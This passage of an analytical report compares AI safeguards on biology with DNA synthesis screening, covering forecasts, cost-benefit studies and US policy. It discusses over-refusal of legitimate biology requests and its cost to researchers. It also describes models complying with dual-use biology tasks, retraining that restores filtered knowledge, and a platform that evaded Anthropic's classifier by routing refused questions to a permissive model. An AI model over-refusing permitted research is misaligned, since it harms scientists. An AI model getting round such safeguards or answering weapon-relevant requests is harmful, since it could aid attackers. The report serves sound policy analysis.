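| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Exploiting security flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 was close to the closed models on science questions and far behind them on software. The science test is too easy to separate leading models well, so the real difference in scientific ability may be larger than the scores suggest. Open models may be closer to the frontier than the general index implies for an attacker who mainly needs scientific explanations, and further behind for one who needs an AI agent to carry out a long project.

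Researchers have measured the lag in a few fields. AISI found that two leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber in October 2026, using a newer open model, and about seven months for a test of assembling furniture from photographs. AISI warns against inferring other abilities from its cyber results, so the lag in biology has to be measured separately.

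### What open models will do in biology

There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI commented that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest. An attacker may get more help from a weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses, in which case GLM-5.2's lag in capability overstates the protection that lag provides.

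CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the restrictions are weak but not how useful the help would be. The result also understates how freely people could use the model, because CAISI tested it with its built-in refusals in place.

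SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers many more models. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 questions of three kinds.

| Number of questions | How a model should respond |
|---|---|
| 249 | Refuse everyone |
| 149 | Refuse the public but answer verified researchers |
| 144 | Answer everyone, including when a harmless question touches on a risky subject |

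SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on dangerous and harmless questions. The most permissive model refused under 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, so the permissive models gained little usefulness by refusing less.

Closed models also changed while SecureBio was finishing its work. Over three months, one model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it handled harmless questions as well as before, while two other models refused less. Developers can therefore correct a closed model quickly, but they can also make it less strict.

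SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. That is true of an attacker who looks for the most permissive model and can run it. But many people use the chatbot they already know, as the poisoning suspects did, and the largest open models need powerful computers or a rented service. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less, so the hardware obstacle is temporary too.

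It is also unclear how much today's open models would help an attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the new model Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a virus. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a trial this small could easily have missed a real benefit.

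For the models of 2025, the delay may already be over. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with its High safeguards as a precaution. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released eight months later, scores 151.6, about the same given the uncertainty in both figures. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, but if the precaution was sensible for GPT-5, a similar concern applies to an open model of the same general ability, whose safeguards nobody can enforce.

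Some biological design tools have no lag because their developers release them openly from the start. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a leading protein-design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software in December 2025. NTI also reports that biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Protection against misuse of openly released tools comes mainly from these weaknesses and from the laboratory work that a design still needs.

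### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering is the information control best suited to open models, because every copy of a model lacks what the original never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in their 2025 study, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. An automated filter used a list of terms to find suspect documents and a classifier to check them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

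The filtered models scored much lower on tests of dangerous biology but about as well on unrelated tests. The filtering also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards that developers add after training.

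But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore limits what a model knows much more than its ability to reason about a document it is given. This could still hinder a novice considerably, since a novice may not know which documents to supply or trust, but it should hinder a trained biologist less. The protection may also shrink as AI agents get better at finding documents on their own.

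The models in the study were small by current standards. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the harmless science left in its training data, so the result needs to be repeated at the scale of a leading open model. The developers of those models would also all have to agree to filter their data, because attackers could use any equally capable model published without filtering.

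Filtering has proved less durable in models trained on biological sequences. Evo 2's missing abilities were partially recovered, and Chan and colleagues cite tests in which a protein model produced hazardous results despite filtering. They conclude that filtering alone is insufficient for biological models. They regard "weight locking", which makes a published model harder to retrain, as a supplement because some informed attempts can defeat it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models, which suggests that removing them will take less expertise over time.

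Before publishing a model, developers could at least check whether a dangerous ability is gone. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of tests for this. The tests cover several aspects of a model's understanding of viruses, since a model that fails one test may still have a related ability.

### Restricting the most sensitive data

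Filtering a model's training data gives limited protection if anyone can download the omitted data and train the model on it. Some researchers therefore want to restrict the data itself. A proposal in *Science* in early 2026 recommended "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would apply to the small part most likely to teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Approved researchers could still use that part, for example inside a secure computing system. Chan and colleagues also recommend that developers classify their training data by risk and leave out sensitive material such as restricted pathogen sequences.

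A rule restricting biological data would do little about data that is already public, because people have copies, but it could do more about data that nobody has produced yet. Biological models have trouble with viral mutations, perhaps partly because suitable measurements are scarce. If so, restricting new measurements could preserve this useful weakness in openly available models for years, whereas restricting a chatbot may delay access by only months.

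It is hard to decide which data to restrict and who may see it. Scientists tracking an outbreak need to share sequences quickly, and the data that would help a model predict a more dangerous variant could also help scientists prepare for one. During the H5N1 dispute, nobody could set up a system for selective sharing in time. A data restriction would need such a system to be working before the sensitive results existed.

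### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Supply-chain controls face a problem like the one open-weight models pose for information controls. A DNA company can examine each sequence because customers must submit it, but the user of a benchtop synthesizer enters it into their own machine. Chan and colleagues warn that an outside supplier may then never see the complete sequence or be able to consider who the user is, what they intend and how their requests fit together.

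According to IFP, these machines are on course to make longer sequences and become more widespread. A manufacturer can check the buyer, but that single check would have to cover everything the machine makes afterwards. It also does not screen a colleague who borrows the machine or a stranger who buys it second-hand.

The main remedy is to build screening into the machine. IFP says modern cryptography makes this possible even for machines without an internet connection. Chan and colleagues want the screening to resist tampering, and they also want user authorisation, audits and regular updates. Without updates, a machine would screen only for the threats listed when it left the factory.

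A benchtop synthesizer, like a published AI model, is under its owner's physical control. But people can copy a model at almost no cost, while manufacturers have to build, sell and ship each machine. They may also keep some influence if the machine needs their supplies or servicing. Benchtop synthesizers should therefore spread more slowly than published models, giving regulators more time to act.

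Few people seem to be using that time. IFP said in June 2026 that nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. In November, Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio wrote that, as far as they could tell, this was still true.

### Orders for shorter pieces

Checks on gene-length orders also become less useful as scientists get better at building genes and genomes from shorter pieces of DNA. The buyer still needs a supplier, but more companies sell short pieces, and each order reveals less.

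Existing software can screen pieces of DNA much shorter than a gene with few false positives, according to IFP. Recognising when several orders belong together is harder, particularly if they go to different companies. IFP describes early work on a shared clearinghouse to detect such orders. Companies would need to trust the clearinghouse with information about confidential research, although Chan and colleagues point to systems that can compare a customer's sequence with a list of hazards without revealing either.

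Using shorter pieces also takes more laboratory work. In the large trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI models gave particularly poor advice on assembling DNA, so for now this gap in screening probably helps trained people more than novices. The gap in screening would widen if AI gave better advice or laboratories automated more of the work.

### Sentinel Bio changes its assessment

In Sentinel Bio's November statement, Monrad and colleagues respond to changes the organization had followed over the previous six months. Gene-length screening is no longer sufficient by itself because methods of assembling genomes from short pieces have improved. Many current screening procedures may also be inadequate without further updates, since AI agents have become more capable. Monrad and colleagues say screening could at some point prove "less robust than we previously hoped".

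They propose to extend screening to ever shorter pieces of DNA, secure benchtop synthesizers and develop screening software that AI-altered sequences cannot easily evade. They are optimistic that these measures will work. They also want controls on other laboratory services and materials, to provide chances to notice an attacker beyond DNA orders.

The statement deserves weight because Sentinel Bio funds DNA screening and has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The organization's optimism about the remedies is less independent. Sentinel Bio does not estimate how many years screening might remain effective, though an estimate would help governments decide how much to spend on it.

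The reassessment also weakens IFP's case for its 80% target, because that case rests partly on a model of gene-length orders. If attackers can get the same result from shorter pieces, 80% coverage of gene-length suppliers will reduce the risk by less than the model predicts.

Gene-length screening still has value. IFP argued in June that attackers don't need sophisticated evasion as long as some suppliers don't screen. If every supplier screened, attackers would lose the easiest route and have to do more work and perhaps make more purchases, each of which someone could notice.

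### What each delay buys

Information control withholds a particular ability until someone releases an open model that has it. By general estimates, this takes four to eight months, and it may be longer before such a model can run at home. Because the delay starts again with each new closed model, safeguards on closed models withhold roughly the last few months of progress at any moment. This matters a great deal if that progress includes the ability to make a novice dangerous, but very little if open models can already do so.

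Supply-chain control delays an attacker only while production depends on a supplier who checks orders. Nobody has a good estimate of when that dependence will end for DNA. The change will probably be gradual, since laboratories have to buy machines and learn to use them, and it may come well before for short sequences than for long ones. Once a laboratory can make what it needs without built-in checks, the supplier loses control over that laboratory, and the release of a new AI model does not restore it.

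To see how much duration matters, suppose the 1,000 attempts in the earlier worked example happen every year. The strong information control prevents 6.4 successful attacks a year, and halving access to materials prevents 5. If the information control lasts six months and then fails completely, it prevents 3.2 attacks, which the weaker supply-chain control would match in just under eight months. If the information control lasts two years, the supply-chain control needs about two years and seven months to match it. These figures leave out the renewal of information control with each new model, so they understate its benefit most when AI is improving quickly.

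The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. IFP sees DNA screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment, which will take years to develop and distribute. Four months is far too short for that, and too short even for most rule-making. A presidential order in May 2025 called for the US framework for DNA screening to be revised or replaced, and the new policy took about 18 months to appear.

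Shorter tasks would fit within the lag between closed and open models. AISI describes the lag in cyber capabilities as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have an unguarded equivalent. In biosecurity, a developer could similarly give screening companies early access to a new model, so that they could update their software before a comparable open model appeared. The information control would then provide time to strengthen a supply-chain control.

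Precursor controls may last longer than DNA screening where a chemical has no good substitute. Making the main methamphetamine precursors takes a large industrial process, and no benchtop machine can make such chemicals the way a synthesizer makes DNA. The more immediate threat, identified by the OPCW's advisers, is that AI will find routes through chemicals nobody controls. There is less evidence about information controls in chemistry. BioTIER, for instance, doesn't yet cover chemical weapons, though SecureBio plans to add them.

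### How to tell that a delay is ending

For information control, testers could give open and closed models the same private biology and chemistry tests and compare the release dates of models with similar scores. This would show how far open models lag behind closed ones in each field, rather than in general. If the lag grew in biology but not elsewhere, that would be an encouraging sign that filtering or data restrictions were working. A randomised laboratory trial comparing novices who use an open-weight model with novices who use only the internet would be more informative. If the model helped novices a lot, an important part of the protection would already be gone, and only a more capable closed model would still be worth restricting for those users.

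For DNA, the figures to watch are how many benchtop synthesizers laboratories own, how many of those have working screening, and how long a sequence they can make reliably without an expert. Regular tests of suppliers would also have to include short pieces of DNA. Gene-length screening would lose most of its value if people with ordinary training could routinely get long, accurate DNA without placing an order that anyone checks.

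This decline would be harder to see than the end of an AI delay. The release of an open-weight model is public, and testers can examine it within days. Manufacturers know how many synthesizers they have sold but may not publish the number, and researchers have kept several tests of DNA suppliers secret to avoid guiding attackers. Governments could ask for the sales figures and the tests in confidence while there are still few machines.

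## What experts forecast and what each control costs

Nobody can count the epidemics that a control has prevented, and the laboratory trials left out most of the obstacles a real attacker faces. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on each control, so they need estimates of its cost and of the risk. The risk estimates currently rely heavily on expert judgement.

### Forecasts with and without the controls

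*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The generalists had strong records in forecasting geopolitical events. Participants gave a baseline estimate, then new estimates assuming that AI had gained certain abilities or that certain controls were in place.

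| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the two controls together remove 0.85 of those points, or about 89%. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average.

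Both controls in this scenario are ambitious. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, and the key findings in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, list only measures against jailbreaking for AI. The fuller description adds that frontier models would have to be proprietary, with closed weights. This removes the main weakness of information control, which is that open-weight models catch up within months. The 0.4% forecast therefore doesn't apply to a world in which companies guard their closed models well while others keep publishing open ones. On the supply side, major economies would require DNA companies to screen both customers and orders.

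### Dividing the credit between the two controls

The 0.4% figure is for both controls together, so we can't tell from it which one the experts thought would help more. If the two were equally strong and their effects multiplied, either one alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to about 0.71%. But the figure fits equally well if AI safeguards alone would lower the risk to 0.45% and screening would add very little, or the reverse.

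The other figures do set a target for each control. A perfect information control would remove all the risk AI adds, returning the total to 0.3% but no lower. Without any AI safeguards, screening would have to remove 76% of the total risk to reach 0.3%, which would be difficult because some human-caused epidemics would not involve a DNA order.

The median forecast with both controls stayed 0.1 percentage points above the baseline, which is a little surprising because screening should also prevent some epidemics that don't involve AI. The experts may have expected a good deal of AI-assisted misuse to get past both controls, or thought that screening could do little about the baseline risk. But the gap is too small to support much interpretation, especially since it compares two medians.

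### Why these forecasts are uncertain

Some of the experts came from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, and people who choose this field may be more worried than most. The generalists gave similar answers, which makes this possible bias less of a concern, though both groups may have relied on the same published arguments.

The experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues, working with SecureBio, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk had risen from 0.3% to 1.5% before the study came out.

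Later forecasters put the risk lower. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people that began after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people are more alarmed by a hypothetical high test score than by one a model has already achieved.

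The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The next decade is unlikely to show which forecasts are right, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and still about 86% if it is 1.5%.

### How the laboratory trial changed the forecasts

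An advantage of the survey by Parry and colleagues is that part of it could be checked. The forecasters predicted how many participants in Active Site's laboratory trial would complete the three core tasks before Active Site announced the results. The trial found that AI gave novices no statistically significant benefit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
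| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they know the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but their poor predictions are a reason not to rely on specialists alone when estimating what novices can do.

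Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered the survey again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Opinions also moved closer together, but the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

A fall of a third is modest for a result that surprised most of the panel. This may be because novices account for only part of the risk. Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. The median estimate of the risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success slightly more than doubled the estimate. These figures fit if people like the novices in the trial account for about a third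 of the original risk, or 0.1 percentage points, which rises to 0.5. The other 0.2 points would stay the same and come from trained people, states and laboratory accidents, since the survey also counted accidental releases.

On those figures, a perfect information control would cut the risk from 0.7% back to 0.3%. Screening would need to remove 57% of the total risk to match that.

The panel expected uplift to stay small through 2030. Its median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But these are forecasts of AI progress, which the earlier panel predicted poorly.

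### The estimated return on DNA screening

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of DNA screening for the UK in December 2025. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, give the analysis's main result as about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar return in the United States.

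When asked about the analysis in February 2026, a British minister neither accepted nor disputed the figures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). He said that CLTR had presented the analysis to officials in January and that the government was monitoring uptake of its voluntary guidance.

The assumptions behind this kind of estimate are clearest in RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which adapts CLTR's model and compares three policies over ten years.

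| EU policy | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that mandatory screening brings €6 in benefits for every €1 spent. Together with the net figure, this implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year. Mandatory screening has the highest return because near-universal coverage leaves attackers few other suppliers, an effect also seen in IFP's model of screening coverage.

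Nearly all of the benefit of screening comes from preventing catastrophes. RAND multiplied the estimated probability of events such as pandemics and attacks on agriculture by the harm they would do, then estimated how much screening would reduce that expected harm. It drew a random value for each of the model's more than 200 uncertain inputs, calculated the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. Running the whole exercise again changed individual estimates by only 5% to 10%, so the random draws had little effect. The estimates could still be wrong if the assumed probability of a pandemic is wrong.

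Assuming the benefits are proportional to that probability, mandatory screening would cost more than it saved only if the true risk were less than a sixth of what RAND assumed. For the British ratio, the threshold would be a little under a third. Forecasts in the middle half of one panel differed 200-fold, far more than either margin, so a sceptic and a pessimist could put their own probabilities into the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

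The estimated return also depends heavily on accidents. RAND assumes that about half of the biological risk comes from accidents and half from attacks. It assigns half of the accident risk to laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, which screening would not affect, and expects screening to prevent almost all accidents elsewhere. If screening also stopped half of the attacks, a figure chosen only for illustration, preventing accidents and preventing attacks would each provide half of the benefit. The return from preventing attacks alone would then be about €3 for every €1, not €6. That would still justify the policy, but the lower figure is the right one for comparing screening with AI safeguards as a defence against weapons.

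RAND models attackers fairly realistically. "Naïve" attackers know nothing about screening and order from any supplier. "Strategic" ones look for a supplier that doesn't screen, buy from abroad or try to evade screening in other ways. They get a limited number of attempts, and one success is enough. The model doesn't include a separate chance of catching them during those attempts.

Lost research is the largest cost that is hard to measure. RAND counts legitimate projects that screening delays, changes, prevents or drives out of the EU, but does not fully count the longer-term effects on innovation. It estimates that these losses would cancel out the benefits only if they were far above its central estimate, because DNA is a small part of research spending. This is plausible for a typical project, but less so for a small laboratory that orders sequences of concern every week.

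The British and European results are not independent, because one model was developed from the other. A gift from Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, helped pay for the RAND study. Under a wide range of assumptions, screening looks cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, but the exact ratio is much less certain.

### What a customer check costs

RAND assumed that investigating the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, and noted that some companies quote $20. Acelas and colleagues, who had language models verify 41 customers, put the cost of each check at $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with AI. A lower cost per check would improve the return on screening.

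Customer screening costs depend mainly on how long a person spends on each customer. According to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a scientist's summary of the study, the researchers valued human time at $54 an hour, based on salaries that a large DNA company had advertised. At that rate, the $14.04 cost of manual screening pays for just under 16 minutes. The $1.18 cost of AI-assisted screening covers both the AI and the person who reviews its report, so the reviewer can have spent no more than about 80 seconds.

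That is very little time to decide whether someone should receive part of a dangerous pathogen. If a careful reviewer needed five minutes, their work alone would cost $4.50. The saving would still be large, at about two-thirds, but smaller than the twelvefold reduction the study reports.

A cheaper search can also be worse in some ways. Models with direct access to publication databases ran fewer web searches, so they missed patents and news articles about a customer's past work. The checks on email addresses missed more warning signs for Chinese customers, who more often use personal accounts. A company could correct for both problems once it knew about them.

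Cheaper checks reduce spending on screening, but they don't help a researcher whose project waits while the company asks for a biosafety officer's approval, unless they also speed up the decision.

### What refusals cost science

No comparable cost–benefit study of AI safeguards appears to exist. Such a study would need to measure how many legitimate requests the safeguards refuse, what the refused users do next, and how much the refusals harm research. It would also need to estimate how many attacks the safeguards prevent, and that estimate would be at least as uncertain as RAND's.

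The available evidence covers only the first of these, and only partly. Anthropic's tests of its revised classifier for Claude Fable 5 suggest that the stronger model could safely have answered about 85% of the biology requests that the original classifier diverted. Between June and August 2026, biologists got weaker answers to those requests or none. However, SecureBio found that nearly all the models it tested answered nearly all of its harmless questions. The burden seems to fall mostly on borderline research, where a company cannot easily tell what is harmless.

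The time biologists lose to AI refusals would probably not be very expensive on its own. If 100,000 biologists each lost ten minutes a week for 48 weeks a year, and their time was worth the same $54 an hour, the cost would be about $43 million a year. Those numbers are invented, but the total would have to be about 20 times higher to approach the cost that RAND's figures imply for mandatory screening in Europe.

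A refusal could do more serious harm if it stops useful work that nobody else is doing. Delaying a vaccine by a year could lead to more deaths than a small attack. But many scientists who are refused can use another model, as the researchers in the customer-check study did.

Developers can reduce the burden that refusals place on researchers by verifying them, as Anthropic does for Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. Those who qualify have to complete an application instead of facing refusals. The burden remains high for students, independent researchers and anyone whose country is outside the programme.

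### Scientists who got round Anthropic's safeguards

Some scientists value these models enough to evade the restrictions. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases of biological research by people in countries where it does not offer service. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions because the people were working scientists and it did not claim they meant harm.

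In one case, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would have made a virus more transmissible. The request came through a commercial platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and when Claude would have refused a question, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. In another case, a flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged most of the help to be clerical.

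The classifier blocked little in the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the other two, researchers worked on toxins, largely for medical uses. The classifier mostly allowed this by design, since it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons and these were trained people studying new molecules.

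Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot serve this kind of research safely, and that the most advanced biological abilities should be offered through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, says such tools should be limited to trusted researchers and denied to those in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing prohibited biological weapons.

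The same cases are evidence of the restrictions' downsides. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If that month was typical, a ban on users in those countries mainly excludes people whose work would be welcome from users in other countries.

But a scientist who means no harm may still be working for a weapons programme. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. For state-linked research, then, a developer that could detect bad intent perfectly could still help a weapons programme, and it could not block that work without also refusing well-meaning scientists.

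The cases also show that blocking a request does not always stop the work behind it. The classifier blocked help with the first grant application, but the scientists continued their research and Claude later helped edit the results. For well-supported professionals, the safeguards seem to have made the help worse and harder to get. A novice without access to a specialist platform might have fared worse, but none of the five cases involved a novice.

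### Who bears the costs

| Cost | Synthesis screening | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Running the checks | DNA companies, and customers if prices rise | AI developers, and users if prices rise |
| Delays and refusals | People who order DNA, especially sequences of concern | Anyone whose question resembles a dangerous one |
| Lost business | Companies that screen while competitors don't | Developers that refuse while competitors answer |
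| Public enforcement | Taxpayers, where screening is compulsory | Taxpayers, where safeguards are compulsory |

Each suspicious order adds to a DNA company's costs, so those costs grow with the number of orders. An AI developer pays a great deal to build a classifier but comparatively little to run it on each additional request, which favours the largest developers. Smaller DNA companies face a similar disadvantage, and RAND recommends light paperwork for them. Franz and colleagues argue that free screening software has already lowered the cost of compliance considerably.

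The two controls differ more in the burden they place on users. Synthesis screening affects people who buy DNA, most of whom never order a sequence of concern and hardly notice the checks. AI safeguards can affect a nurse asking about a toxin or a student revising for an exam. A refusal usually matters less to them, though, than a delayed order does to a laboratory.

Closing the weights of frontier models would affect many more people. Everyone who relies on open models would lose out, and most of them never ask about biology. Nobody appears to have estimated that loss, though the experts who forecast a risk of 0.4% assumed that governments had accepted it.

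## How laws divide duties between AI developers and suppliers

Governments partly decide who bears the costs of these controls by choosing whom to regulate. The US federal government has put duties on people who sell and buy DNA, but few on AI developers, because Congress has passed no law establishing broad regulatory powers over AI, as the Congressional Research Service notes. California, New York and the European Union do regulate the developers of the largest AI models, but leave them considerable choice about which safeguards to use.

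### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, including through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, a supplier must do four things to qualify:

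- check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a screening system that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep its records for at least eight years

Members of the industry's main consortium already keep screening records that long, so the last rule mostly affects other companies. Independent testing is a bigger change. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screening systems and suppliers. The April 2024 framework also made careful purchasing a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but it let suppliers vouch for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

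Under the policy, operators of verified screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. This makes it riskier for a buyer refused by one company to try another.

The 2024 framework covered only the sale of benchtop synthesizers. The new policy requires the machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is close to the built-in screening that IFP and Chan and colleagues wanted. But Gigi Gronvall points out in 王's report that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones.

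Most of the penalties fall on the buyers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to give biosafety officers much more work.

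The White House issued the policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. The policy will phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. Much of that timetable depends on NIST producing the standards first. NTI notes that NIST's duties are subject to available funding, and Endy doubts that the money is assured.

Esvelt also objects to the 50-nucleotide threshold because it exempts orders for shorter pieces from screening. The threshold is still far shorter than a gene, so the policy goes well beyond the gene-length screening that Sentinel Bio now considers insufficient on its own.

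### Buyers without federal research money

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to apply its checks to all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes many will. A supplier that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

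This gap is serious because a lone attacker without an institution is very unlikely to have a federal grant, yet is the kind of buyer customer screening should catch most easily. The policy directly regulates buyers who mostly have institutions to vouch for them. It affects other buyers only if suppliers choose to extend the checks to them, so its protection against an attack depends on those voluntary decisions.

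Certification may also reduce the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve, because a list of certified suppliers would reveal which companies are uncertified. Some of those companies may still screen their orders, though.

In RAND's model for the European Union, mandatory screening had about four times the net benefit of a condition on research funding, which is roughly what the United States has now adopted. The US figures could differ.

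### Bills that would cover the whole market

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would close most of this gap. Republican Tom Cotton introduced it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in January 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, wherever the company is based. The rules would also apply to those who make or resell the machines that synthesize DNA or RNA.

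| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that must screen | Those that want certification | All that sell to people in the United States |
| Customers affected | Recipients of federal life-science funding | All US customers |
| Records | At least eight years | No period specified |
| Reports to law enforcement | Required | Not specified |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |
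| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The bill addresses Esvelt's worry about orders divided among several companies. Suppliers would submit information to a shared system that could detect when such orders belong together, without exposing their customers' confidential research. Auditors would test suppliers at random times, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before facing penalties. To limit the burden on science, suppliers could offer faster review to universities with a good record, and they would not have to screen customers for clearly harmless products.

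The bill is weaker than the policy in two respects. It does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records for a set time or to report suspicious buyers to the police. Both duties matter for deterrence. The Commerce Department might add them when it writes the rules, but Congress could remove the doubt by including them in the law.

S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracking page *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action by the end of April. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), sponsors introduced the House bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's official title concerns the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it too would reach beyond federally funded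 research.

In November, NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill. If it passed in the spring and the Commerce Department took the full year, binding rules would arrive in 2028.

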